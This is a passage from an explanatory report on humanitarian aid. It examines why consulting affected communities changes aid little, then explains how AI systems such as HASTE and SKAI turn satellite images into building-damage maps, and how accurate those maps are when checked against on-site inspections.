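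Results from newer surveys are similar but vary more between countries. Ground Truth Solutions' *What crisis affected communities need from a humanitarian reset* (2025) draws on more than 34,000 conversations in 12 countries over two years, and concludes that not enough aid is reaching the right people. In Sudan, 75% of views on the fairness of aid were negative, according to Trumanitarian's *Less of the Same*, an interview with Ground Truth Solutions' head of policy, Sophie Tolstrup. In the state of South Darfur, 70% of more than 400 people did not know how agencies decide on distribution, allAfrica reported in 2025. Sudan is at war, so these figures are weak evidence of how fair aid is after a storm or an earthquake.

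Chad was the exception. Tolstrup's organisation found that people there felt respected and able to give feedback, but thought aid did too little to help them become self-reliant. They said they could handle problems with food and water themselves and wanted investment in infrastructure, farming and adaptation to climate change. In the 2022 survey, only 8% of Chadian respondents had said that aid covered their most important needs. The two surveys may not be comparable, but they suggest that agencies can respect people and listen to them without giving them the aid they ask for.

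ALNAP's 2026 review of the sector compared the views of aid workers and recipients. In 2025, 67% of aid workers rated their targeting of people in most urgent need as good or excellent, and 51% of recipients agreed, according to Lowy Institute's *The aid system is doing less with less*. 53% of recipients said that aid met their most important needs. The recipients' ratings are better than criticism of the sector might suggest, but they include only people who received aid, and those whom the targeting missed would surely have rated it lower.

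### Why consultation often changes little

Konyndyk and Worden (2019), in *People-Driven Response*, argue that consultation has changed little because of how the aid system distributes money and power. Donors and agencies have incentives that conflict with what recipients want, recipients have little power over either, and conditions in the field complicate matters further. On this account, better guidelines and sincere listening will not help much, because agencies will still answer to their funders.

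Suppose a donor gives an agency a six-month grant for 2,000 shelter kits in the invented town, and the agency must report how many it delivers. At a meeting in the old quarter, residents say they would rather have cash to pay local masons. The manager agrees, but the grant is for kits, so to give cash she would have to ask the donor to amend it, cancel a bulk order and explain why her delivery figures will be late. If she hands out all 2,000 kits anyway, her report will show complete success. Residents can therefore end up with kits they didn't choose even when nobody involved is dishonest or indifferent.

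Aid workers interviewed for *Accountability to affected populations* described the same pressures. Buying standard items in bulk keeps costs down, and short projects leave little time to adjust. Some donors had responded to worries about results by tying money to particular projects and demanding more detailed reports, which left agencies even less able to adjust. Consultation also needs staff and money.

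Donors impose little penalty on organisations that ignore what people say. CHS Alliance concluded in its 2026 report that organisations still do not consistently face consequences for ignoring their commitments. The heads of the large agencies have accepted part of this criticism through their joint committee, the IASC. A discussion paper from IASC (2024) states that inflexible funding prevents a rapid response to people's changing priorities, and that reform needs a political commitment to "cede power and control".

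Fear of fraud is another reason for tight control. Sattler cites a colleague's argument that giving $100 million to a large agency with little fraud can result in as much waste as giving $1 million to tiny groups with a lot of it. Because the first grant is a hundred times larger, this does not show that small groups waste less per dollar. Her more persuasive point is that donors look hard for theft but seldom count the waste in aid that people did not want. Ground Truth Solutions has recorded recipients selling such aid for less than it was worth.

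Money is only part of the explanation. The UN and its partners coordinate aid through sector groups called clusters, such as shelter, health and food, but people do not describe their lives by sector. In the same review, staff in Chad said that communities often asked for help to avoid the next crisis, which no cluster covered. Even with unrestricted funding, an agency would also have to decide who speaks for a community and whom to believe when its members disagree. In Burkina Faso, one man wanted local leaders to identify newcomers in need, while another said that the people in charge might delete names from the list.

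### Cases where people changed the aid

If the incentive account is right, consultation should change aid only where the people who hear the request also control the money. Ukraine offers a fairly direct comparison. A volunteer in Kyiv told Shea and Sattler's interviewers that his or her association easily switched from hot meals to water filters when people asked. Local contractors working for large international organisations could not make such changes because they had no authority to depart from the plan. Both groups were local and close to the people they served, so closeness alone does not explain the difference.

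Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms rank highest on Arnstein's ladder. There are more than 600 of these community-run relief groups, and for years most of their money came from Sudanese people abroad. The Lowy Institute describes them as the country's central relief network. According to Trumanitarian, they use very local cash transfers to adapt quickly to what people need. They fit the incentive account well, since their funding did not depend on an institutional donor's plan. Control can also burden residents, as many local leaders work without pay and at great personal risk.

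People can also gain influence by withholding something that an agency or government needs. In the Central African Republic, a village asked a charity to repair its schoolrooms, and the charity built latrines instead. The angry villagers drove the charity out, which stopped the project but did not get the schoolrooms repaired. The protesters in Dolakha, Nepal, had more to bargain with, because the government needed people there to sign grant agreements. Of these cases, Dolakha is the closest to a dispute over a damage map, and the grievance procedure, backed by political pressure, helped people there.

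Nigeria fits this account less well. Among cash and voucher recipients there, 60% felt consulted, an unusually high share, and a youth leader in one camp said that when vendors brought poor food or vouchers failed, "we report it and we see changes immediately." These were ordinary aid programmes that gave recipients no special power. The changes were small and cheap, and a manager could probably make them without asking a donor. Managers elsewhere could have done the same, but people in most of the countries surveyed rarely described anything similar, so some agencies evidently do not use the freedom they already have.

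A project in Chad tries to make more use of that freedom. Concern Worldwide's *What communities have taught us about effective and accountable humanitarian aid* (2026) describes how the charity and Ground Truth Solutions asked communities what good aid means, then looked for changes that agencies could afford. Communities said that good aid meets essential needs on time, supports people's independence, involves them in decisions and communicates clearly. The response plan for Chad was only 21% funded in October 2025, which severely limits what agencies can change. The project produced a tool for making choices, and the tool's value will depend on whether agencies choose differently after using it.

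The cases support Konyndyk and Worden's argument on large decisions, such as what kind of aid to bring and where. They support it less on small corrections, where a team's habits seem to matter as much as its donor. The cases are few, and researchers chose them as worth reporting, so they cannot show how common either pattern is. But they do fit the remedies Konyndyk and Worden propose, which include giving aid recipients influence at every level of decision-making and collecting their views through channels independent of the agencies.

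### Participation in the humanitarian reset

The funding crisis forced a reform in 2025, though not the one that Konyndyk and Worden had proposed. Tom Fletcher, the UN's relief chief, launched the "humanitarian reset", centred on the narrower response plans. Lilly and Pearson recount that planners originally aimed to reach 189.5 million people in 2025 but cut that number sharply in June, and write that trust in the process is "evaporating among humanitarians and even some donors". ALNAP's *Humanitarian Year in Review* (2025) reports that in Mali and South Sudan the cuts led to food shortages and more sexual violence, among other consequences.

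Affected people might most want a say in decisions about whom to leave out. Ground Truth Solutions argued in 2025 that the reset should start from what people had told its interviewers, and asked whose preferences would drive the cuts. Narrower plans make those preferences harder to honour, because seeds, a repaired school or a flood wall fall outside an emergency package, however often an agency consults the people who ask for them.

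The reset did create an opening for local organisations. The Lowy Institute reported in March 2026 that there was momentum towards letting them lead clusters, and that aid agencies were discussing coordination by area, which would let a local group lead in the area it knows. Coordination by area could also help with requests that fit no single sector, and give residents of a badly ranked neighbourhood one place to take their case. So far the shift in power is small. In 2025 local organisations received 4.3% of humanitarian funding directly, and national NGOs held 11% of the seats on the teams that lead the response in each country, while UN agencies, international NGOs and donors held 79%. Arnstein used the term "placation" for giving people a few seats when the majority can always outvote them.

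The sector has also given communities more of a platform. The 2026 Humanitarian Networks and Partnerships Week, a large annual conference, included a Community Day whose themes included "transition of power", and Fletcher took part in a public conversation with four keynote speakers, according to ICVA's *HNPW 2026 Report* (2026). Session organisers submitted commitments afterwards. A conference can put people's priorities in front of powerful officials, but it doesn't decide how aid budgets are allocated.

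The Grand Bargain is up for renegotiation because its current phase ends in 2026. Oxfam (2026) calls the progress of its first ten years "real but fragile" and wants a more focused forum to protect it. NEAR, a network of civil society organisations from the global South, is more critical. Its *Under pressure* (2025) calls a bargain steered mainly by international actors ineffective and no longer legitimate. NEAR puts more hope in national groups that bring local organisations, which are closest to affected people, together with signatories in countries such as the Philippines, Colombia and Lebanon. NEAR's *The Grand Bargain Annual Meeting* reports that representatives of these groups asked signatories at the meeting for deeper engagement in their countries, ten years after donors and agencies promised a revolution in participation.

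## How does a satellite image become a map of damaged buildings?

Affected people could also have a say in making a damage map, because much of what it shows depends on decisions by analysts, officials and programmers. HASTE, the Microsoft tool used to map the Venezuelan coast, is a good example because Robinson and colleagues describe it step by step. The team used the slower of its two methods in Venezuela.

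### From image to damage score

HASTE starts by joining images taken after the disaster into one picture of the area. By then, somebody has already decided which area to photograph. Copernicus, the European Union's emergency mapping service, accepts requests only from authorised users. EENA's *Copernicus Emergency Management Service system, aid in crisis management* (2024) lists these as national contact points, European Commission services, and other countries and international institutions that apply through the Commission. A village mayor would have to persuade one of them to request a map. After the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, Copernicus analysed 57 areas, according to MIMU's *Conclusion of Copernicus EMS Activation*, and its maps could not show ruined houses outside them.

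HASTE then loads building footprints from open databases and attaches every result to one of them, so a house without a footprint gets no score. Many systems take their footprints from OpenStreetMap, a world map made by volunteers. Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) warn in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* that OpenStreetMap has errors and gaps, particularly where towns grow quickly or few people have mapped. That describes many informal settlements. One outline may also cover several dwellings, which would then share a score. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Building damage assessment* tells volunteers to redraw or subdivide such outlines so that the damage information is meaningful, but this happens only if someone decides that a settlement is worth the time.

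Next, an analyst draws shapes around a few examples of intact buildings, damaged buildings and background. HASTE uses these examples to train a segmentation model, which assigns one of the three classes to every pixel. The model needs few examples because it starts from a network already trained on ordinary photographs. A full round of labelling, training and review takes one to two hours. The analyst's examples define what counts as damage across the whole scene. If she labels only flattened houses as damaged, the model has little basis for recognising partly collapsed ones.

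She can also sweep a coarse shape over a large area that looks undamaged. Training then minimises this quantity:

$$L = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} CE(\hat{y}_i, y_i) + \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} p_i(\text{damaged})$$

Here *S* is the set of precisely labelled pixels, and the first term (the cross-entropy, *CE*) grows when the model's predictions for them are wrong. *C* is the set of pixels in the coarse area, and the second term is the average probability of damage that the model gives them. This reduces false alarms with little effort. But if an analyst drew the coarse area over the old quarter of the invented town, where walls have failed under intact roofs, she would train the model to find less damage there and in any street that looks similar.

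The trained model classifies the whole scene, and HASTE calculates a damage fraction, *d*, for each building:

$$d = \frac{D}{V}$$

Here *V* is the number of usable pixels inside the building's outline, and *D* is how many of those the model classifies as damaged. A 10 by 10 metre house covers 400 pixels if each pixel is half a metre wide. If 40 of them are unusable and the model classifies 90 of the other 360 as damaged, the fraction is 0.25. The house counts as damaged if the map's user sets the threshold at 0.2, but not at 0.3.

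HASTE also calculates the fraction with margins of 10 and 20 metres around the outline, to allow for misaligned footprints and rubble that has spilled outside. The margins may not help much. Suppose the back wall of the woman's house in the old quarter collapsed, leaving 60 square metres of rubble in her yard and no visible damage inside the outline. Without a margin, her damage fraction is zero. A 10-metre margin increases the measured area from 100 to about 814 square metres, so the rubble makes up only 7% of it. In a crowded quarter, the margin would also include the neighbours' houses. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss rubble outside the outline and does not count damage under an intact roof.

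For Jamaica in 2025 and Madagascar in 2026, the team estimated total damage only for buildings larger than 50 square metres, about 7 by 7 metres. There is a technical reason to set a minimum size, because small buildings cover few pixels, but many poor families live in smaller homes, which would be missing from the total.

After Hurricane Melissa, cloud hid 65,000 of the 110,000 building footprints in the Black River area of Jamaica. HASTE rightly marks such buildings as unknown, but somebody still has to decide how to treat them in the headline figure. If cloud hides half of a town's 10,000 buildings and 600 of the visible ones are damaged, an official could report 600 damaged buildings or estimate 1,200. The estimate assumes that the hidden buildings were damaged at the same rate as the visible ones. The count of 600 covers only the visible buildings, but readers may easily take it for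 the whole town.

The team checks most maps against an analyst's reading of the same imagery. The resulting precision and recall scores measure how closely the model agrees with the analyst. Neither the model nor the analyst can detect damage that isn't visible from above.

### Scoring a town from a few labelled houses

HASTE's faster method does not train an image model. It uses a network that other researchers have already trained on large image collections, which converts each small patch of the picture into a list of numbers called features. HASTE averages the features of the patches inside each footprint, so that every building ends up with one list, *x*. The analyst clicks on a few buildings and labels them, and her browser fits a logistic regression, a simple formula for the probability of damage:

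$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

The program chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that labelled damaged buildings get a high *p* and labelled intact ones a low *p*, with a small penalty on large weights. It can start with three labelled buildings if they include at least two classes. Each new label updates the scores across the whole town within seconds, so the analyst can see the effect and correct obvious mistakes.

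Robinson and colleagues tested this method on past disasters using ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen damaged building gets a higher score than a randomly chosen intact one. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect method would give 1. With 1% of the available labels (a few dozen buildings per disaster), the best features reached 0.84, while a conventional network trained on the same labels reached 0.77. With 10% of the labels, the method reached 0.91, higher than the 0.88 of a conventional network trained on all of them.

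These are good results for so little labelling, though the team cautions that the test images were better aligned than most images in a real response. The results also depended on the choice of features. MOSAIKS, HASTE's default, is fast and needs little computing power, but it reached only 0.70 with 1% of the labels, so an analyst in a hurry who keeps the default may get a much poorer ranking.

The faster method is also worse for people whose homes have no footprint, because it scores only known footprints. The segmentation method produces a map of pixels first, so anyone who looks can still see damage between the footprints.

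### Why models trained on past disasters lose accuracy

HASTE needs new labels for each disaster because a model trained on earlier disasters often does worse on a new one. Many such models were trained on xBD, a public dataset of satellite images taken before and after 19 disasters (Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues, *xBD*, 2019). It contains 850,736 building outlines and exactly half as many damage labels, presumably because each building appears in both a before-image and an after-image.

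Annotators outlined each building on the image taken before the disaster, laid the outlines over the image taken afterwards and gave each building one of four grades: no damage, minor damage, major damage or destroyed. Experts from NASA, the US emergency agency FEMA and the California Air National Guard then checked random samples and found that 2–3% of the labels were wrong. Because the grades are based only on images, a model that reproduced them perfectly could still miss damage that an inspector on site would find.

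The selection of disasters in xBD is also uneven. At least 11 of the 19 struck the United States, none struck Africa, and only one is described as an earthquake, in Mexico City in 2017. More than three quarters of the graded buildings are undamaged. A model trained on xBD therefore learns from many examples of intact houses and American storm damage, but far fewer of collapsed concrete buildings.

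High scores on xBD can hide this problem. *A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset* (2024) notes that the test images come from the same disasters as the training images. The scores therefore measure how well a model classifies other buildings from disasters it was trained on.

Valentijn, Margutti and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Hazard and Spatial Transferability of a CNN for Automated Building Damage Assessment*, ran a more realistic test for the Netherlands Red Cross. They trained a model without any images from the disaster under test and compared it with one trained on that disaster. They scored both by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each damage grade and then averages across grades, so rare grades count as much as common ones. For the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri, a model trained on four other wind disasters scored 93% as high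 as the locally trained model. For the 2017 floods in Nepal, the best model trained on other disasters scored only 53% as high.

Damage can look quite different from one disaster to another. In Joplin, damaged buildings looked browner because their roofs had broken, while in Nepal they looked greener because of the water around them. Yet Valentijn and colleagues compared 13 disasters and found that neither the type of hazard, the region nor the satellite's angle explained why the model did well on some and badly on others. An agency would therefore struggle to predict on the first day of a new disaster whether the model would perform as it did in Joplin or as it did in Nepal. The team still considered the Joplin result encouraging for emergency use, but recommended great care and some manual checking.

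Models can also rely too much on a building's surroundings. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery*, found that all nine models they tested missed a third to a half of the damaged buildings that stood among mostly intact ones. To test whether the surroundings were the cause, they digitally moved intact buildings into damaged neighbourhoods without changing the buildings' own pixels. In disasters other than floods, the models then classified 73–87% of these intact buildings as damaged.

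This shortcut works well on xBD because damage tends to cluster. Outside floods, only 10% of its damaged buildings have mostly intact surroundings, compared with 43% in the Turkish town of İslahiye after the 2023 earthquakes. If a family's house is the only ruined one on the street, it is therefore particularly likely to be missing from the map. HASTE was not among the nine models, but training on the local scene does not by itself rule out the same fault. Guo and colleagues also built an add-on, but it reduced errors on buildings unlike their neighbours by only 8–18%.

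Many of these models also need matching images from before and after the disaster. Comparing the two helps distinguish new destruction from structures that already looked that way (Goudemant and Francesconi, 2026, *Optimizing Latent Representations for Robust Building Damage Assessment Onboard Earth Observation Satellites*). But Cioppa and colleagues point out that many developing regions have no reliable earlier images, and that old ones omit houses built since. Even a recent pair may not line up because the satellite took the images from different angles, so the outline of a house can fall on the street beside it. HASTE avoids this problem by using only the after-image, but this makes it easier to mistake an unfinished house or an old ruin for new damage.

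### How the mapping systems compare

Other systems divide the work between people and software differently. Google Research and the World Food Programme (WFP) built SKAI, and the WFP also has a radar tool called ABDA. The Netherlands Red Cross uses Automated Damage Assessment (ADA), and Texas A&M University developed CLARKE for drone images.

| System | Images | Who or what grades each building |
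|---|---|---|
| Expert mapping | Mostly optical, often before and after | Analysts, by eye |
| HASTE | Optical, after only | A model trained on an analyst's labels from the same scene |
| SKAI | Optical, before and after for detailed maps | A model adjusted with analysts' labels from the same disaster |
| ADA | Optical, before and after | A model trained on past disasters |
| ABDA | Radar, before and after | An automated comparison |
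| CLARKE | Drone, after only | A model trained on past disasters |

Copernicus still relies mostly on experts, who mark affected buildings as points labelled destroyed, damaged or possibly damaged. A place without a point may be intact or unexamined, as Cioppa and colleagues note. The work is also slow. According to Valentijn and colleagues, one person can manually assess fewer than 100 buildings an hour, so the 72,000 buildings that HASTE covered in Venezuela would take one person more than 700 hours.

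Mapping agencies also have to decide how many grades of damage to use. Copernicus had five until October 2017. *Building Damage Assessment Chapter* (2018), guidance from IWG-SEM, an international working group on emergency mapping, recommends four because analysts could not reliably tell the lower grades apart from above. By then, the UN Satellite Centre (UNOSAT) had introduced a two-grade scale for natural disasters, damaged and not damaged. With fewer grades, analysts put fewer buildings in the wrong one, but a house that is barely standing may get the same label as one that has lost some roof tiles. The lowest grade in the guidance is "no visible damage", with a warning that such a building may still have structural damage, which an agency hides if it shortens the label to "undamaged".

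*AI from Google Research and UN boosts humanitarian disaster response* (Bromley, Jauer and Matias) describes how UNOSAT now combines its analysts with SKAI. A general model first produces a rough heatmap from an image taken after the disaster, which helps the analysts choose where to look more closely. They label a sample of buildings there, adjust a second model with those labels and run it over the whole area. An analyst then reviews and corrects the results before UNOSAT publishes them. In tests on nine past emergencies, this let the team cover seven times the area and produce first findings in a sixth of the time. But the best models needed at least 500 examples of each class, more than a small town with 200 ruined houses can supply.

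A neighbourhood that looks intact on the heatmap may not get a closer assessment. The version of SKAI that UNOSAT uses mainly detects severe damage and destruction, according to UN Global Pulse. In Myanmar, the World Food Programme used SKAI to analyse 460,000 buildings and found nearly 4,000 severely damaged or destroyed, while Copernicus estimated that 17,843 buildings were affected across its 57 areas. The two counts used different areas and definitions, so a family's damaged house that was still standing could be included in the larger count but not the smaller one.

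ADA does not use local labels. According to the Netherlands Red Cross' *ada-collection*, the software detects buildings in the before-image, filters out noise, classifies the damage with a ready-made model and applies a threshold. Because it draws its own footprints, it can include houses missing from public databases if they appear in the before-image and the filter does not discard them. The ready-made model is fast, but it may transfer as badly to a new event as the one Valentijn and colleagues tested on Nepal. They also found that the usual threshold of 0.5 was probably not the best for separating destroyed buildings from the rest. Margutti (2021), one of the tool's developers, judged the tool good enough for first estimates but in need of more work.

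ABDA compares radar images from the European Sentinel-1 satellites, which can be taken at night and through cloud. After a magnitude 7.4 earthquake in Colombia in August 2026, it assessed 2.1 million buildings in under five hours for less than US$20, according to the World Food Programme (2026). The images' pixels are about 10 metres wide, so a small house may fill only one. Speckle and distortions in the images also blur the edges of buildings. ABDA is therefore better suited to choosing which districts to inspect than to judging the damage to one family's home.

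Drones provide far more detail than satellites, with pixels of 2–5 centimetres compared with 30–50 centimetres (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025, *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*). Their system assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes of computing time after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. But its best model had a macro F1 of only 0.554 on disasters that were not in its training data, and misaligned building footprints reduced performance by at least 39%. Emergency managers decide where the drones fly, partly using hazard models such as flood maps, so an error in a flood map could leave a badly hit street without images.

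By November 2026, 125 responders from 63 agencies had trained on CLARKE, according to Texas A&M (2026). Manzini and colleagues report that in an earlier course for 91 practitioners, only one question was about how the researchers had evaluated the model. The other questions were about whether the results would fit into the practitioners' existing work. This focus is understandable under pressure, but it suggests that residents can't count on the map's users to ask how many homes it misses.

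### From buildings to people

Agencies need to know how many people require food or shelter, so someone has to convert the number of damaged buildings into a number of people. After the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey, Microsoft's lab estimated that 3,800 buildings were damaged in four cities. It then overlaid the damage map on WorldPop, a dataset that estimates how many people live in each small cell of a grid, and put the number of people affected at 160,000, or about 42 per damaged building.

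The result of such an overlay depends on the counting rule. Suppose a grid cell has 200 residents and 20 buildings, five of them damaged. If the agency assumes the residents are spread evenly over the buildings, it counts 50 people as affected. If it includes everyone in the cell, because damaged streets and broken pipes affect the neighbours too, it counts 200. Forty-two people per building could reflect large blocks of flats, a broad definition of "affected", or both.

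If the map misses a building, an estimate based on damaged buildings also leaves out the people who live there. Population grids usually start from a census, so they can undercount people who arrived later or whom the census never reached. These are often the same people whose homes have no footprint. Averages also hide crowding. If the agency assigns ten people to every building in the cell, a house shared by four families counts the same as a house where one person lives alone.

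## How accurate are damage maps in real disasters, and whom do they miss?

Researchers have rarely checked damage maps against on-site inspections, so an agency that uses a count of damaged buildings to estimate how many people were affected seldom knows how inaccurate that count is. Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature in *Now you see it, Now you don't* and found only two studies that compared automated damage labels with inspectors' findings for individual buildings. One covered 830 buildings in Mississippi and the other 172 in Beirut. Studies of the February 2023 earthquakes in Turkey add some evidence, but they rely on small samples or imperfect records.

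### Hospitals and dialysis centres in Turkey

Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder (2025), in *Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage*, tested two damage maps of Antakya, Kahramanmaraş and İskenderun. Microsoft led the work on one, using a forerunner of HASTE, and Google and the World Food Programme made the other with SKAI. The researchers placed 25 hospitals, 13 dialysis centres and 454 pharmacies on both maps. They counted a facility as damaged on the Microsoft map if the model classified more than 40% of its building as damaged, and on the Google map if the building's score passed the threshold Google had set for that city.

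They could measure accuracy only for the 38 hospitals and dialysis centres, because nobody could supply reliable records for the pharmacies. Seven of the 38 were damaged, and each model found three of them, a recall of 43%.

| | Damaged | Found by Microsoft's model | Found by Google's model | Source of the "truth" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals (25) | 3 | 3 | 2 | Two reviewers reading satellite images |
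| Dialysis centres (13) | 4 | 0 | 1 | Turkish Nephrological Institute |
| Total (38) | 7 | 3 | 3 | |

With so few damaged facilities, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 10% to 82%, so the map could miss nine in ten damaged facilities or fewer than two in ten. One more correct flag would have raised recall to 57%. Specificity was high. Of the 31 undamaged facilities, Microsoft's model wrongly flagged two (94% specificity) and Google's wrongly flagged one (97%).

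The good results for hospitals are weaker evidence than they seem. Reviewers judged hospital damage from satellite images, so a hospital with cracked columns under an intact roof would have counted as undamaged, and a model that missed the damage would have counted as correct. For dialysis centres, the damage records came from the national nephrology body. One model found none of the four damaged centres and the other found one. Ramachandran and colleagues attribute the gap between hospitals and dialysis centres to size, since hospitals are larger and stand further from their neighbours. They may well be right, but seven damaged facilities are too few to separate the effect of size from that of an easier test.

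According to Direct Relief, the medical charity where Schroeder works, dialysis centres and pharmacies also waited a long time for ground inspections. A remote assessment would therefore have been especially useful for dialysis centres, where the models found least.

The two maps often disagreed about which facilities were damaged. To measure this across all 492, the researchers used Cohen's kappa:

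$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of facilities on which the maps agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each had flagged its actual number of facilities at random. Microsoft's map flagged 51 facilities and Google's flagged 21. Because both left most facilities unflagged, they would agree on 86% by chance. They agreed on about 91%, roughly a third of the way from 86% to 100%, which gives a kappa of 0.32. Researchers usually call this "fair" agreement. The totals imply that both maps flagged only 13 of the 59 facilities that at least one flagged. In İskenderun kappa was just 0.05, barely better than chance. Whether a damaged pharmacy there appeared on an agency's list could depend on which company's map the agency used.

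The researchers then looked at satellite images of 50 facilities to see what had gone wrong. In 13 cases Microsoft's building outlines had merged several small buildings, so intact neighbours diluted the damage to one of them. Google's data sometimes split a large building, such as a hospital, into several points. In 11 cases at least one model had misjudged the damage, and six of those buildings appeared to have collapsed completely. Total collapse may be harder to detect than agencies would expect, because a heap of rubble may no longer look like a building. The satellites also took their images at different times, which may explain some of these misses.

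Averaging over small areas improved recall. The researchers divided the cities into cells about 350 metres across, calculated the share of damaged buildings in each, and counted every facility in the worst quarter of cells as likely to be damaged. Recall rose to 71% for Microsoft and 57% for Google. A model that misses a dialysis centre may still detect damage to enough of its neighbours to flag the cell. But the rule also flags every intact facility in a flagged cell, so specificity fell to 87% for Microsoft and 84% for Google. Some of the gain in recall probably came from flagging more places, since the share of pharmacies that Microsoft's map flagged rose from 10% to 23%.

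Averaging is therefore better for prioritizing areas than for making decisions about a particular building. It can help an agency decide where to put a field hospital, one of the uses Ramachandran and colleagues propose, but it will not reveal the only damaged clinic in an otherwise intact district.

### Checks on site and checks against images

Microsoft's own results for HASTE and its forerunners look much better, but most of them come from an easier kind of check.

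| Disaster and place | Recall | Precision | How the team checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, Rolling Fork, 2023 | 80% | 86% | On site |
| The same tornado | 74% | 96% | By image |
| Wildfire, Lahaina, 2023 | 99% | 96% | Apparently by image |
| Hurricane Melissa, Black River, 2025 | 96% | 82% | By image |
| Hurricane Melissa, Montego Bay, 2025 | 86% | 71% | By image |
| Hurricane Melissa, St Elizabeth, 2025 | 76% | 91% | By image |
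| Cyclone Gezani, Toamasina, February 2026 | 97% | 79% | By image |
| Cyclone Gezani, Toamasina, March 2026 | 83% | 87% | By image |

Robinson and colleagues do not describe the Lahaina check separately in the HASTE report. They say their checks rely on images except where field data exist, and the only such place they name is Rolling Fork.

*Rapid building damage assessment workflow* (Robinson, Fobi Nsutezo and colleagues, 2023) describes the Rolling Fork test in detail. American Red Cross workers inspected 909 addresses in the town, and the researchers matched 830 of them to a building outline within 20 metres. They left out the other 79. The software had probably placed some of these addresses wrongly, but the method also cannot score a home without an outline, and the test would have left out any such home.

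The researchers counted only "major damage" and "destroyed" as damaged, so a family whose home had minor damage was in the undamaged group. The map found 80% of the damaged buildings overall and 90% of the destroyed ones, so it found fewer than 80% of those with major damage. It flagged any building with even one pixel classified as damaged, which is the lowest possible cut-off, so changing the cut-off could not have recovered the buildings it missed.

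Before the inspectors' results arrived, the team had checked the same map against its own reading of 250 buildings in the satellite image. Precision was 96% in that check and 86% in the on-site inspection, while recall was somewhat lower in the image check. The two checks used different samples and definitions, so they are only roughly comparable, but they give reason to doubt that an image check can replace an inspection. The very high figures for Lahaina are still plausible, because fire destroyed most of the damaged buildings there and burned ground is easy to see from above.

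Earthquake damage is harder to see. Voelker, Milillo and colleagues (2024), in *The EEFIT Remote Sensing Reconnaissance Mission for the February 2023 Turkey Earthquakes*, compared several maps with the Turkish environment ministry's on-the-ground building survey. Microsoft's model-generated map agreed much better with the Copernicus map, which analysts had made by reading satellite images (a correlation of 0.62), than with the ministry's survey (0.29).

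The Copernicus analysts' own map showed as standing 50.3% of the buildings that the ministry had recorded as collapsed. Some of these may not have been analysts' mistakes, because the ministry's data were preliminary, some points on the two maps may have referred to different buildings, and "collapsed" in one scheme may not have meant quite the same as "destroyed" in the other. Even so, a model that agreed perfectly with the analysts could have missed many collapsed buildings.

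Manzini and colleagues found a similar problem after three US hurricanes. They compared the damage labels that people had assigned to the same 15,814 buildings from satellite and drone images. The labels differed for 29% of the buildings, even when the researchers used the satellite view that agreed best with the drone. Satellite images generally led to lower damage grades. Among buildings that appeared to have major damage in drone images, those given a lower grade from satellite images outnumbered those given the same grade by more than two to one. Among buildings that appeared destroyed, the two groups were about equal in size. Without inspections, the researchers could not tell which label was right for a given building.

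This may help to explain why St Elizabeth, where HASTE used aerial photographs, had the lowest recall of the three Jamaican areas. Aerial photographs are sharper than satellite images, so an analyst can see more damage in them and the model has more to find. If this explanation is right, some of the recall figures from satellite images are higher partly because the analyst could see less of the damage.

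Researchers also disagree about which kind of image works best for earthquakes. *Earthquake damage mapped more comprehensively and accurately by radar satellites*, a study from the Earth Observatory of Singapore, found that radar maps of the Turkish earthquakes outperformed maps made from much sharper optical images, whether by software or by people. The researchers were evaluating their own radar maps. Voelker and colleagues tested a NASA radar map with 30-metre pixels and found that it could not show damage to individual buildings.

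### Why a single score can mislead

Copernicus missed half of the collapsed buildings, yet its map agreed with the ministry's survey on 96.1% of buildings overall, because most buildings were standing. The score that developers use most often, F1, avoids that particular trap by ignoring the undamaged buildings that a map correctly leaves unflagged. It combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) as follows:

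$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

But F1 gives precision and recall equal weight. In the invented town with 2,000 damaged buildings, a map with 90% precision and 70% recall misses 600 of them and raises about 160 false alarms. A map with 70% precision and 90% recall misses 200 and raises about 770 false alarms. Both have an F1 of 0.79, although the first misses three times as many damaged buildings.

In October 2026, Cioppa and colleagues argued that the field's reliance on one overall score is theoretically fragile. A score near the maximum is informative, but one in the middle of the scale is hard to interpret. The score can also change depending on whether "damaged" or "undamaged" is the class to be detected, and the usual choice is no longer obvious in a city where most buildings have fallen. Developers who all optimise for the same score tend to produce similar models. In one recent earthquake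 challenge, the results were so close that the organisers recognised the top four entries.

A good overall score can also hide a specific weakness. Of the nine models that Guo and colleagues tested, the one with the highest overall score ranked fifth on buildings that differed from their neighbours. These buildings made up 3.6% of the test set, so even serious errors on them barely affected the overall score. When the researchers digitally removed buildings and left only their damaged surroundings, the seven models in this test still assigned damage to 56–89% of the empty sites.

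Cioppa and colleagues' more serious objection is that nobody can reliably predict from past tests how well a model will do on new data, or even which of several models will do best. They cite a contest to detect illegal waste dumps. Every entry performed acceptably on the test set, but on the final set none had a better F1 score than random guessing. For damage mapping, they cite tests on BRIGHT, a large collection of images from 14 disasters. The average overlap between the areas models marked and the correct areas was about 50% when the models had trained on labels from the disaster in question, and below 40% when they had not.

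HASTE avoids part of this problem because analysts retrain it for each disaster and its reports give precision and recall separately. But its recall also varied, from 76% to 96% within Hurricane Melissa alone, so an agency using it after the next hurricane cannot assume either figure.

This variation in accuracy can change how areas rank. Suppose two Jamaican districts each have 1,000 damaged buildings, and the map performs in one as it did in Black River and in the other as it did in St Elizabeth. It would flag about 1,170 buildings in the first, including false alarms, and about 840 in the second. A coordinator comparing the raw counts would think the second district had almost 30% less damage. Microsoft's published estimates for Jamaica use the results of the checks to correct for such errors, but an agency that counts coloured buildings on the map would be using uncorrected figures.

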